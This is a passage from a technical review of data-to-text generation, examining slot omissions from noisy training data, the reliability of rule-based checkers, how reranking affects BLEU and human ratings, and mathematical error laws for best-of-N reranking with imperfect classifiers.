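| Only omissions corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% | 0.24% |
| Fully cleaned | 0.97% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Correcting omissions produced most of the improvement. A manual check agrees with this. The researchers examined 100 outputs for each of the four training sets, all with the learned reranker, without knowing which system had written which text:

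| Training data | Missing slots | Slight disfluencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 14 |
| Only additions corrected | 23 | 14 |
| Only omissions corrected | 1 | 2 |
| Fully cleaned | 0 | 5 |

They found no added or wrong-valued slots in any of the 400 texts.

The generator seems to have omitted slots because people had done so. Dušek and colleagues were more cautious because correcting the omissions appeared to reduce additions as well, but their error counts show this reduction only with a reranker. Without one, additions on the original test set rose from 2.8 to 6.0 when the omissions were corrected. On the cleaned test set, correcting only the additions cut the generator's own additions from 39.4 to 2.2 but increased its omissions. The counts without a reranker thus suggest that each kind of noise mainly causes the same kind of error.

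But noise in the training data alone doesn't explain why omissions were so much more common. Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022), in *E2E Refined Dataset*, corrected the labels by hand and found almost as many additions (10,028) as omissions (10,931) in the original training data. Additions were rarer in the output partly because the test inputs leave little to add. They contain 6.91 of the eight possible attributes on average, and many contain all eight. Even allowing for this, the generator without a reranker omitted 15.8% of the slots it could omit and added only 0.4% of those it could add.

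In Juraska and Walker's experiments on E2E, replacing greedy decoding with beam search raised the slot error rate from 1.60% to 2.85% for T5-small and from 1.97% to 3.39% for BART-base. On ViGGO, whose writers had to express every slot, beam search lowered it from 1.65% to 0.95% for T5-small and from 2.70% to 2.02% for BART-base. A plausible explanation is that noisy data makes omissions moderately probable, and beam search then amplifies them because shorter texts tend to have higher log-probabilities. Cleaning the data removes these omissions.

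Other early generators also omitted content. Agarwal and colleagues found omissions but no additions in their generator's top-ranked outputs. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Data-to-Text Natural Language Generation* (2018) reports that omission was the most frequent content error in a manual check of 90 E2E inputs. The generators most often dropped family-friendliness, a yes-or-no slot whose value does not usually appear word for word in the text.

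### How far to trust the oracle

The "oracle" here is a script with a limited list of phrases, so it can make mistakes. In the hand checks, it was wrong on 19.5% of the human-written texts but only 2 of TGen's 400 outputs, so it is a good measure for TGen.

The script is less reliable for other generators. On outputs from all the main Challenge systems, it disagreed with Dušek and Kasner's entailment method on 8.9% of the texts when the kind of error also had to match. For *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation*, Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues (2022) had people re-examine the 100 disagreements from the original study. This time, the original judges sided with the entailment method in 48 cases and the script in 36, while two new judges sided with the entailment method in 44 and the script in 41. In the remaining cases, both methods were wrong or the judges could not decide.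 So the script was wrong in at least 44% of the disagreements, or about 4% of all the texts, compared with 0.5% for TGen alone.

Another problem is that the oracle selects texts with the same script that scores them. The manual check covered 400 outputs from TGen with its learned reranker, but the oracle searches ten candidates for one that the script accepts, so it has more chances to find a text that the script misreads. If the script wrongly accepted one faulty text in 200, independently for each candidate, it would accept at least one text in about 5% of lists of ten faulty texts.

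In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied metric interference in machine translation, where using a metric to choose the output can inflate that metric's scores. They used one metric to choose among 20 candidate translations from English to Chinese, then scored the chosen translations with several metrics. Choosing with COMET, a trained neural metric, raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. Scores on related metrics can be inflated too, so evaluating with a similar metric doesn't reliably solve the problem. Using a metric to filter the training data caused weaker distortions than using it to choose the output.

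The restaurant experiment used the same script to select texts and to score them, but some evidence suggests that the oracle's gains were mostly real. With the original training data, all five overlap scores rose along with semantic accuracy, unlike BLEU in the translation example. In Juraska and Walker's E2E experiments, SEA-GUIDE came within 0.06 percentage points of the aligner without using the aligner to select texts.

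When two good systems differ only slightly, their order can depend on the checker. Harkous and colleagues compared their system DataTuner with the oracle version of TGen on the cleaned E2E data. The script, which had helped select the oracle's texts, rated 98.0% of them as accurate and 97.3% of DataTuner's. DataTuner's own classifier, which had helped select DataTuner's texts, rated 99.3% of them as accurate and 98.9% of the oracle's.

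Using the script to clean the data may also hide errors. When the script fails to recognise a phrase, it deletes the corresponding slot from the input, so a correct text now contains an addition. This happened to a text about Cotto that mentions "a price range of £20". A generator trained on such pairs could learn to invent prices in the same wording, and the script would not count them. Toyama and colleagues found only 23 omissions in the cleaned training data, but 4,475 additions and 5,795 wrong values. Some of these may reflect differences in their labelling rules, such as those for price ranges.

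The manual check is somewhat reassuring because it found no semantic errors in the 100 outputs from the system trained on the fully cleaned set. However, finding no errors in 100 texts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, compared with the script's figure of 0.8% for this system.

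## What reranking does to overlap scores, fluency and human judgements

With noisy training data, TGen's learned reranker raised BLEU by about three points while removing slot errors. Other rerankers have made texts more accurate without raising BLEU, and BLEU sometimes fell. The effect on BLEU depends largely on whether the human reference texts mention the facts that reranking restores.

### Why overlap scores can move either way

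Suppose the input describes Cotto as a coffee shop by the riverside near The Portland Arms, but the only reference is "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Portland Arms". The reference omits the riverside, as does one of the real E2E texts about Cotto that Dušek and colleagues print. A system that produces the reference sentence gets the maximum BLEU score of 100.

A reranker might instead select "Cotto is a coffee shop in the riverside area near The Portland Arms". This text expresses every slot, but only 9 of its 13 words, 7 of its 12 word pairs, 5 of its 11 three-word sequences and 3 of its 10 four-word sequences match the reference.

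Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed the score as a quick substitute for human evaluation of translations. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the matching shares for sequences of one to four words, and BP is the brevity penalty. The complete text gets 48.4, so it loses more than half of the possible score for stating a correct fact.

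The brevity penalty can have the opposite effect. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the output. If the crowd worker had written the complete sentence, the incomplete one would still match well, with 9 of 9 words, 7 of 8 pairs, 5 of 7 triples and 3 of 6 sequences of four. This would give a score of 74.8, but the text has only 9 words against 13, so the penalty multiplies the score by 0.64:

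| Output | Reference omits the riverside | Reference mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the riverside | 100 | 47.9 |
| Mentions it | 48.4 | 100 |

With both references, both outputs would score 100, because a word sequence can match any reference and BLEU compares the output's length with that of the reference closest in length. The original E2E test set has about seven references per input, and BLEU adds up matches and lengths over the whole set. Reranking therefore tends to raise BLEU when the generator's first choices are clearly shorter than the references, and has less room to raise it when the references omit the same facts as those first choices.

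METEOR is more favorable to complete texts because it penalizes an omission more than an extra fact. Its original version gives recall, the matched share of the reference, nine times the weight of precision, the matched share of the output. If the reference omits the riverside, the complete text scores 0.96, before a deduction for breaks between the matched words. If the reference mentions the riverside, the incomplete text scores 0.71.

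Very short outputs had low BLEU scores in the E2E Challenge. The entries Sheff2 and Chen averaged 17.2 and 16.3 tokens per text, compared with 24.0 for the human references. They scored 54.4 and 58.6 BLEU, while TGen scored 65.9. In the Challenge report, Dušek and colleagues suspect that a severe brevity penalty lowered the two entries' scores. A reranker that restored the missing slots would probably have raised them.

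### A reranker that lowered all five scores

Agarwal and colleagues submitted three versions of their character-by-character generator to the Challenge. One had no reranker, one used the reverse model that reconstructs the input, and one used the classifier for omissions. The Challenge report gives these scores:

| Version | BLEU | NIST | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 66.76 | 8.54 | 44.85 | 69.91 | 2.23 |
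| Reverse model | 66.69 | 8.54 | 44.84 | 69.91 | 2.22 |
| Classifier | 65.34 | 8.53 | 44.35 | 68.29 | 2.15 |

The classifier lowered every score. The version without a reranker ranked fourth by BLEU among more than 60 submissions, and the classifier version ranked 18th. Agarwal and colleagues still chose the classifier version as their main entry because they found that both rerankers preserved the content better. They describe BLEU and correct content as moving in opposite directions, but give no error rates for the three versions.

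The scores probably fell partly because the references contain omissions. The classifier's reliance on finding slot values in the text may also have lowered them. A candidate that copies "riverside" from the input is more likely to pass than one that says "by the river", even if crowd workers often wrote "by the river". The reverse model hardly changed the scores, perhaps because it required an exact reconstruction and so left most of the generator's first choices in place.

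The human evaluation can't show whether the classifier helped, because crowd workers rated only the main entries. They judged 59% of the texts from the classifier version free of missing or added information, compared with 69% for TGen. They marked missing information in a third of the classifier version's texts, so many omissions remained even if the classifier removed many others.

### How people rated reranked systems

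Across the whole Challenge, entries with a reranker got better ratings for overall quality. Crowd workers compared five texts for the same input at a time, and a ranking algorithm combined their judgements. The neural systems Adapt, TR1, Zhang, Chen and Sheff2 took the last five places. None of them reranked its candidates for content, whereas every sequence-to-sequence system above them did.

Reranking did not seem to make texts unnatural. Among 21 systems, the overall winner, Slug2Slug, ranked second or third for naturalness, while TGen and the entry by Agarwal and colleagues both ranked between fourth and eighth. These are ranges because the exact ranks are uncertain. The comparison is only suggestive, since the systems differed in many other ways. Adapt, for example, deliberately varied its wording, which may have lowered its quality scores.

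Overlap scores would have ranked the systems rather differently. Zhang had a BLEU score of 65.5 and the highest ROUGE-L of all 21 systems, but crowd workers judged only 43% of its texts complete and free of additions. TUDA, which used hand-written templates, had a BLEU score of only 56.6, but 74% of its texts met that standard, and it placed between second and fourth for quality.

The scores also predicted ratings of individual texts poorly. Dušek and colleagues calculated correlations between five overlap scores and the human ratings for each system, and none reached 0.2. For Agarwal and colleagues' entry, the correlation between BLEU and quality was 0.09. The 1.4-point drop in BLEU that their classifier caused is therefore weak evidence that readers would like the texts less.

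### Mixed scores and steady fluency in DataTuner

Harkous and colleagues provide a better comparison, because people rated DataTuner's output with and without its classifier. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for the generator's first choice and the second is for the reranked output. Fluency is on a seven-point scale.

| Dataset | BLEU | METEOR | Fluency | Fluency of human texts |
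|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDC2017T10 | 37.2 → 37.7 | 38.4 → 38.9 | 4.87 → 4.79 | 5.05 |
| WebNLG | 52.9 → 52.4 | 41.9 → 42.4 | 5.20 → 5.23 | 5.21 |
| Cleaned E2E | 43.6 → 43.6 | 39.0 → 39.0 | 5.46 → 5.46 | 4.42 |
| ViGGO | 53.4 → 53.6 | 39.1 → 39.4 | 5.76 → 5.77 | 5.34 |

On WebNLG, reranking lowered BLEU by half a point and raised METEOR by half a point. Crowd workers' judgements agreed with the METEOR result, as they rated 84% of the reranked texts accurate, up from 80%. The fall in BLEU fits the Cotto example, where added facts can lower the share of matching word sequences. METEOR did not fall on any of the four datasets. Harkous and colleagues note that an earlier study found METEOR to be the only overlap score that correlated with semantic accuracy.

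Reranking barely changed fluency. The largest difference was a fall of 0.08 points on LDC2017T10, and the other three were 0.03 or less. This is unsurprising, because even the fifth candidate in DataTuner's beam is likely to be good English.

The raters saw all versions of a text together, including the human one, and scored each for fluency with a slider. They rated DataTuner's texts well above the human ones on E2E and ViGGO. Harkous and colleagues found that some low-rated human texts were informal or badly constructed, such as "It serves Chinese food for less." Matching the human texts is therefore not a very high standard on these datasets.

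Fluency ratings may also reflect factual errors. A competing system wrote that an airport "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", which is grammatical but absurd, and Harkous and colleagues suspect that raters marked such texts down for fluency. If so, a reranker could improve fluency ratings just by removing nonsense, though any such effect was too small to notice for DataTuner.

The accuracy ratings came from the same samples of 150 texts per dataset. Three crowd workers compared each text with a human-written one and decided by majority vote whether it conveyed the same facts, with nothing missing, added or repeated. They did not see the meaning representation, which would have been hard for them to read. A complete output could therefore be rated inaccurate if the human text omitted a fact, so the ratings may understate the benefit of restoring omitted facts.

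Across all four datasets, crowd workers judged 510 of the 600 reranked texts accurate, compared with 496 without reranking. Harkous and colleagues tested whether each version differed significantly from earlier systems and human texts, but not whether the two versions differed significantly from each other. Marking each token in the generator's input with the type of field it belonged to raised the number of accurate texts from 466 to 496, about twice the gain from reranking.

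### BLEU and slot errors with SEA-GUIDE

Juraska and Walker tested whether SEA-GUIDE, which tracks slot mentions through the generator's attention, reduces errors at the expense of overlap scores. They compared it with greedy decoding, plain beam search, and beam search reranked by their slot aligner. Each cell gives BLEU, followed by the slot error rate as the aligner measured it:

| Dataset and model | Greedy | Plain beam | SEA-GUIDE | Slot aligner |
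|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO, T5-small | 51.9 / 1.65% | 54.0 / 0.95% | 54.1 / 0.49% | 54.1 / 0.24% |
| ViGGO, BART-base | 52.4 / 2.70% | 54.4 / 2.02% | 54.5 / 1.1% | 54.7 / 0.39% |
| ViGGO, T5-base | 52.7 / 0.61% | 53.4 / 0.66% | 53.6 / 0.46% | 53.6 / 0.19% |
| ViGGO, BART-large | 50.8 / 5.50% | 53.5 / 1.78% | 53.3 / 1.41% | 53.8 / 0.27% |
| E2E, T5-small | 67.0 / 1.60% | 66.7 / 2.85% | 67.5 / 0.04% | 67.5 / 0.02% |
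| E2E, T5-base | 66.8 / 1.85% | 66.7 / 3.94% | 68.2 / 0.05% | 68.2 / 0.03% |
| MultiWOZ, T5-small | 36.7 / 1.15% | 35.9 / 1.06% | 36.0 / 0.60% | 36.0 / 0.41% |
| MultiWOZ, BART-base | 37.2 / 1.18% | 36.3 / 1.12% | 36.3 / 0.63% | 36.4 / 0.40% |

BLEU barely reflected the slot errors that plain beam search added on E2E. T5-base's BLEU score fell by only 0.1 points, while its slot error rate more than doubled. On ViGGO, beam search raised T5-base's BLEU score but also slightly increased its slot errors.

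Compared with plain beam search, reranking changed BLEU by at most 0.3 points on ViGGO and 0.1 on MultiWOZ. On E2E, it raised BLEU by 0.8 points for T5-small and 1.5 for T5-base. Both T5 models also had their highest beam-search slot error rates on E2E, so reranking had the most missing content to restore there.

On E2E, SEA-GUIDE raised T5-small's BLEU score and removed almost all slot errors, but lowered its ROUGE-L score from 69.4 to 69.0 and its CIDEr score from 2.361 to 2.340. Multiple references may partly explain this. ROUGE-L uses the highest precision and recall achieved with any of the references, so an incomplete output can score well by matching an equally incomplete human text.

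On MultiWOZ, greedy decoding had the best BLEU scores. Beam search scored 0.8 or 0.9 points lower, and reranking did not recover the difference. A developer who chose the decoding method by BLEU would pick greedy decoding and get nearly twice as many slot errors as with SEA-GUIDE.

Juraska and Walker conclude from the high overlap scores that fluency did not suffer, but they did not ask people to rate it. They give one example of a text that has no slot errors but still sounds wrong. The same sentence describes Mirror's Edge Catalyst as "a pretty bad game" and expresses a wish that Steam offered it. Wishing for a bad game is odd, but neither a slot count nor BLEU is designed to detect that.

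The tuning experiments show a trade-off more clearly. With BART-base on ViGGO, Juraska and Walker switched on SEA-GUIDE's three components for tracking slots one after another:

| Active components | Slot error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain beam search) | 2.04% | 54.3 |
| Word-for-word mentions | 0.91% | below 54 |
| Word-for-word and paraphrased mentions | 1.39% | above 54.5 |
| All three | 1.09% | almost unchanged |

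When only the word-for-word component was active, BLEU and the slot error rate fell together as the researchers varied its threshold, and the error rate was lowest at a threshold of 0.9. This is probably because the component recognises only copied wording, so the reranker ranks candidates that repeat the input above correct paraphrases that are closer to human texts. Agarwal and colleagues' classifier may have had the same bias.

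The component for paraphrases gives those candidates a chance of being selected again, but it also misclassifies some unmentioned slots as mentioned. BLEU was highest when this component's threshold was about 0.3 and dropped quickly at higher thresholds. Above 0.5, the component had almost no effect. The component for omitted slots then removed some of the false mentions while barely lowering BLEU.

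The trade-off is small, roughly half a BLEU point, and does not always occur. With T5-small, adding the component for paraphrases improved both BLEU and the slot error rate. A developer can therefore often reduce errors without losing BLEU, provided the classifier recognises paraphrases as well as the exact wording of the input.

### Judging a reranker by its own measure

DataTuner's classifier can also be used for evaluation, by counting the texts it labels accurate, but this score is biased in favor of reranked output. DataTuner replaces the generator's first choice only if the classifier rejects it and accepts another candidate. Each replacement therefore adds one to the count, whether or not the new text is better, so reranking can never lower the score.

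Harkous and colleagues also measured accuracy with hand-written scripts, except on LDC2017T10, for which they knew of none. The table gives the percentage of accurate texts before and after reranking:

| Dataset | Classifier | Script | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDC2017T10 | 70.5 → 81.8 | – | 77.3 → 78.0 |
| WebNLG | 81.4 → 91.7 | 54.1 → 58.1 | 80.0 → 84.0 |
| Cleaned E2E | 99.0 → 99.3 | 97.1 → 97.3 | 90.7 → 92.0 |
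| ViGGO | 92.8 → 97.2 | 82.3 → 74.5 | 82.7 → 86.0 |

The rise in the classifier's score equals the share of texts that reranking changed. On LDC2017T10 this was 11.3%, or about 17 changed texts in a typical sample of 150. In their sample, crowd workers judged only one more text accurate after reranking. Many replacements must have swapped one correct text for another or one faulty text for another, unless improvements and mistakes nearly cancelled out.

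The classifier's choices were more useful on the other two datasets where it changed many texts. On WebNLG, reranking probably changed about 15 texts per sample, and crowd workers judged six more texts accurate than without it. On ViGGO, it probably changed about seven, and they judged five more accurate. On the cleaned E2E data, reranking changed only about 0.3% of the texts, which explains why the overlap scores stayed the same. Crowd workers still counted two more accurate texts there, so differences of one or two texts may well be noise.

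On ViGGO, the score from the script, Slug2Slug's slot aligner, fell by 7.8 points while the other two measures rose. An earlier ViGGO system had used the same aligner for reranking. Measured with the aligner, that system's accuracy was 90.9% and DataTuner's was 74.5%. Measured with DataTuner's classifier, the figures were 92.8% and 97.2%. Each system therefore scored higher than the other on the measure it had used to select texts. Crowd workers preferred DataTuner by 86.0% to 80.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

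On the cleaned E2E data, the script scored the oracle version of TGen slightly higher than DataTuner, 98.0% to 97.3%. Crowd workers, however, accepted significantly more of DataTuner's sample, 92.0% compared with 86.0% of TGen's.

Selection does not explain the whole 12-point gap between the script's and the crowd workers' figures for TGen, because crowd workers were stricter than the script even with texts it had not selected. Without its classifier, DataTuner scored 97.1% by the script and 90.7% by the crowd workers, a gap of 6.4 points. In the E2E Challenge, the script found no errors in TUDA's texts, while crowd workers marked missing or added information in 26%. Selection may therefore explain five or six of the 12 points. This estimate is rough, because the 86.0% figure comes from 150 texts and has a margin of error of more than five points.

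One way to check for such inflation is to use a second measure that played no part in the selection. For MultiWOZ, Juraska and Walker also calculated the share of texts in which exact matching failed to find a slot value. These are the reductions in errors compared with plain beam search:

| Model and reranker | Measured by the aligner | Measured by exact matching |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, aligner | 61% | 47% |
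| T5-small, SEA-GUIDE | 43% | 29% |
| BART-base, aligner | 64% | 41% |
| BART-base, SEA-GUIDE | 44% | 29% |

Measured by exact matching, the reductions shrink by a similar proportion for both the aligner and SEA-GUIDE. Selecting texts with the aligner could inflate the score the aligner gives them, but SEA-GUIDE used neither measure to select texts. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from exact matching itself, which counts correct paraphrases as errors. The aligner also remains ahead of SEA-GUIDE by exact matching, so its advantage is probably real. However, exact matching is not a fully independent check, because the aligner looks for many of the same words.

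## How errors fall with more candidates when the classifier is imperfect

A longer n-best list is more likely to contain a correct text, but it also gives the classifier more wrong texts to mistakenly accept. Which effect is larger depends on the pattern of errors in both the candidates and the reranker.

In the simplest case, each candidate is wrong with the same probability ε, independently of the others, and the reranker always picks a correct text if the list has one. The output is then wrong only if all N candidates are wrong:

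error = ε × ε × … × ε = ε^N

If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, a perfect reranker fails only when every candidate is wrong. Its error rate is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, with five candidates and 0.0006% with ten. A reranker that picks at random has a 30% error rate regardless of the number of candidates. Real rerankers have error rates between these two.

### Rerankers that sometimes pick a worse candidate

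Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, compare reranking to sending a message several times over a noisy line. They describe an imperfect reranker with the Mallows model, a standard statistical model of rankings. The true order runs from the best candidate to the worst, with every wrong candidate below every correct one. The probability that the reranker produces a given order is multiplied by a fixed factor q for each swap of neighbours needed to restore the true order. The paper writes q as e^(−λ), where λ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the selection rules. A q of 0 means a perfect reranker, and a q of 1 a random one.

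Only the top place matters for the output. The second-best candidate is q times as likely to end up there as the best, the third-best q² times, and so on. With q = 0.5 and five candidates, the chances are about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%. If two of the five are wrong, the reranker therefore outputs a wrong text just under 10% of the time. Averaging over the possible numbers of wrong candidates gives

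error = ([q(1 − ε) + ε]^N − q^N) / (1 − q^N)

With ε = 0.3, q = 0.5 and N = 5, the term in square brackets is 0.65, and the error is (0.116 − 0.031) / 0.969, or about 8.8%. A perfect reranker would reduce the error to 0.24%. For long lists, the imperfect reranker's error is close to 0.65^N, so it still shrinks exponentially towards zero, and the reranker does about as well as a perfect one whose generator is wrong 65% of the time.

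Being better than random is not enough for that. In a counterexample from the same paper, the chances of reaching the top place fall evenly from the best candidate to the worst, in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1 for a list of five. The error is then

error = [ε(1 − ε) + Nε² + ε] / (N + 1)

which approaches ε² and never reaches zero. With ε = 0.3, it is 16% for five candidates, 9.4% for a hundred, and never less than 9%. On a long list, this reranker is about as good as drawing two candidates at random and outputting the better one, which fails only if both are wrong.

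### Candidates that share their mistakes

So far we have assumed that candidates fail independently, but texts from one generator often fail together. Farinhas and colleagues model this by giving each input its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, set the average rate, α / (α + β), and how much the rate varies between inputs. The rate is near 0 for easy inputs and near 1 for hard ones, where generating more candidates achieves little.

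With a perfect reranker, the error then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−β), which is much slower than exponential. For α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the average candidate is still wrong 30% of the time, but ten times as many candidates only divide the error by about five. The formulas give these error rates:

| Candidates | Perfect reranker | Mallows, q = 0.5 | Evenly falling chances | Perfect reranker, shared mistakes |
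|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 23% | 23% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 8.8% | 16% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.2% | 12.8% | 6.6% |
| 20 | under 0.0001% | 0.02% | 11% | 4.1% |

With five or more candidates, shared mistakes do more harm in this example than the mediocre Mallows reranker does.

They are also common in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses 10,000 attempts by the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solves the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one for 96% of the problems. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

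TGen shows a similar gap. When it was trained on noisy data, its first choice was wrong for 69.5% of the inputs. 11.4% of its ten-candidate lists contained no correct text, compared with the 2.6% expected if each candidate had failed independently 69.5% of the time.

### Tests on code and medical translation

Farinhas and colleagues fitted their formulas to half of 400 Python problems and checked them on the other half. DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a language model for programming, wrote 200 programs per problem. The reranker ran each program on one test case and chose a program by majority vote among the results. A program counted as wrong if it failed any of three test cases.

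The translation experiment used 971 English sentences about COVID-19 for fitting and 2,100 for testing. TowerInstruct 13B produced 50 translations of each into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian. A translation counted as unacceptable if it scored below 0.85 on COMET-22, a metric that uses a human reference. One reranker used a quality estimator that needs no reference. The other chose the translation most similar, on average, to the other candidates.

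The curves fitted the unseen data reasonably well. The fitted parameters imply that a perfect reranker would reduce errors from 24% with one program to about 4% with 200, and from 18% with one translation to about 3% with 50. The reranker that compared translations with each other left fewer errors than the quality estimator. However, it measured similarity with COMET-22, the same metric used to decide which translations were acceptable, so some of its advantage may come from the kind of metric interference that Pombal and colleagues describe.

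The Mallows model was too optimistic for these rerankers. A version with heavier tails, in which very poor candidates reach the top more often, fitted better. Its tails get heavier as a parameter γ falls below 1, the value at which it is the same as the Mallows model. Farinhas and colleagues prove that the error still goes to zero in this version if γ is above 0. For majority voting on code and for the quality estimator, the fitted value was 0.001.

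That is so close to 0 that the proof makes no practical difference. With the values fitted for majority voting, the formula gives an error rate of about 6% on an input where 30% of the candidates are wrong, whether the list has a hundred candidates or a million. Two of the three fitted rerankers therefore behave as if their error rates could not fall below some level above 0.

### The floor set by false acceptances

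*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) finds a floor on the error rate of a system that draws candidates until a checker accepts one. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong candidates, drawing more candidates does not correct those errors.

Suppose 20% of a generator's texts are wrong, and the classifier accepts 95% of correct texts and 10% of wrong ones. Of all the texts the generator produces, 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% are correct and accepted, while 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% are wrong and accepted. The share of errors among accepted texts is therefore

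0.02 / (0.76 + 0.02) = 2.6%

Further candidates only reduce the risk that the classifier accepts none, which is 0.22^N:

| Candidates | Correct output | Wrong output | No text accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 92.7% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.05% |

If the system outputs a rejected text when the classifier accepts none, the total error falls from 20% with one candidate to 6.4% with two and 3.4% with three, and approaches 2.6% as more are added. Nearly all the reduction comes from the first five candidates.

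The floor is much higher for difficult inputs. With the same classifier, the floor is 9.5% if half of the candidates are wrong and 49% if nine in ten are. False acceptances therefore matter most where the generator is most often wrong, such as on inputs with many slots.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a related formula for mathematics answers that pass only after many attempts. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and one answer in ten passes, about 9% of the passing answers are wrong. If only one in fifty passes, about half are. On real answers, human experts also found more false acceptances among those that had taken more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated the problem.

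### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the floor using two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results. The researchers used these tests as the imperfect checker. They then used the extended versions of the two sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests, to determine whether an accepted program was really correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task and model for HumanEval+, and 50 for MBPP+.

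Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For several models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring these models up to GPT-4o's level. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

Iyengar found a seemingly opposite result on HumanEval+, where the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The earlier result was about the floor, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. A strong model's rare mistakes tend to be subtle, so more of them pass, but they are still a small part of all accepted programs. In a hypothetical example where the tests accept every correct program, a model that is right 10% of the time and has 5% of its wrong programs accepted has a floor of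 31%. A model that is right 90% of the time and has 30% of its wrong programs accepted has a floor of 3.2%. A classifier's false acceptance rate therefore has to be measured again whenever the generator changes, even if the new generator is better.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, an accepted wrong program a penalty, and no accepted program a value of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With low penalties, some models could benefit from many more attempts.

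The reason is that failure reveals something about the task. In the values estimated for the language model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% of the tasks are easy, with correct programs 87% of the time, and the rest are hard, with correct programs 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. If all earlier attempts have failed the tests, the chances for the next one are:

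| Attempt | Task is easy | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

A task that reaches a third attempt is almost certainly hard, and a false acceptance is then more likely than a correct one. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt does more harm than good.

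The same reasoning applies to text generation if the system has a safe alternative, such as the template in Challa and colleagues' weather system. If the system must output one of its candidates, more attempts may still be worthwhile.

Mathematics has a similar problem when a program checks only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning as well. They tested general Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics, with up to 256 solutions per problem for some tests. Accuracy mostly rose with the number of solutions, whether they judged only the final answer or the reasoning too, but the gap between the two measures remained.

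The gap was especially wide for coverage. When people checked the reasoning, the advantage of an oracle (a perfect selector) over a trained reward model (a model that scores answers) shrank considerably. Part of the oracle's apparent improvement may therefore come from solutions that it wrongly counts as correct.

### Why one model reaches zero and the other does not

The results differ because the two papers assume different rerankers. In the Mallows model, the reranker compares candidates by their true quality, with some noise. A wrong text usually has to be ranked above dozens of correct ones to come first in a list of a hundred, so errors become less likely as the list grows. In the resampling model, a wrong text that the classifier accepts is as likely to be chosen as any accepted correct text. Among a hundred candidates, the classifier in the earlier example would accept about 76 correct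 texts and two wrong ones, so about 2.6% of the accepted texts would be wrong, the same as before.

A yes-or-no classifier with a systematic blind spot fits the second description better. If it treats "place" as a mention of the coffee shop, "Cotto is a place near The Bakers" will pass no matter how many correct texts are on the list. A classifier that gives graded scores might do better or worse, depending on which texts score highest. Iyengar proves that when a system picks the highest-scoring candidate, its accuracy approaches the share of correct texts among those with the top score as the list grows.

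Three invented classifiers illustrate this. All of them reject 5% of correct texts and 90% of wrong ones, and the generator is again wrong 20% of the time. The first gives only yes-or-no verdicts. The other two can also label an accepted text "very sure". The second does so for 60% of all correct texts and 1% of wrong ones, and the third for 2% of correct texts and 5% of wrong ones. If each system picks at random among the texts with the best label, the error rates are:

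| Candidates | Yes or no | Top label reliable | Top label unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 35.8% |

The third system gets worse with more than three candidates because a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong text that the classifier confidently labels correct. A test with only three candidates would show little sign of this.

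*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that this problem is general. Accuracy depends on the shape of the classifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct candidates accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the threshold changes. With many candidates, accuracy depends on the end of the curve with the strictest thresholds, which has little effect on results with few candidates, so performance with many generally cannot be predicted from performance with few. Picking the highest-scoring candidate and drawing candidates until one passes a threshold reach the same accuracy with unlimited computation, but drawing until one passes is more accurate for a fixed amount of computation. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems agreed with the theory.

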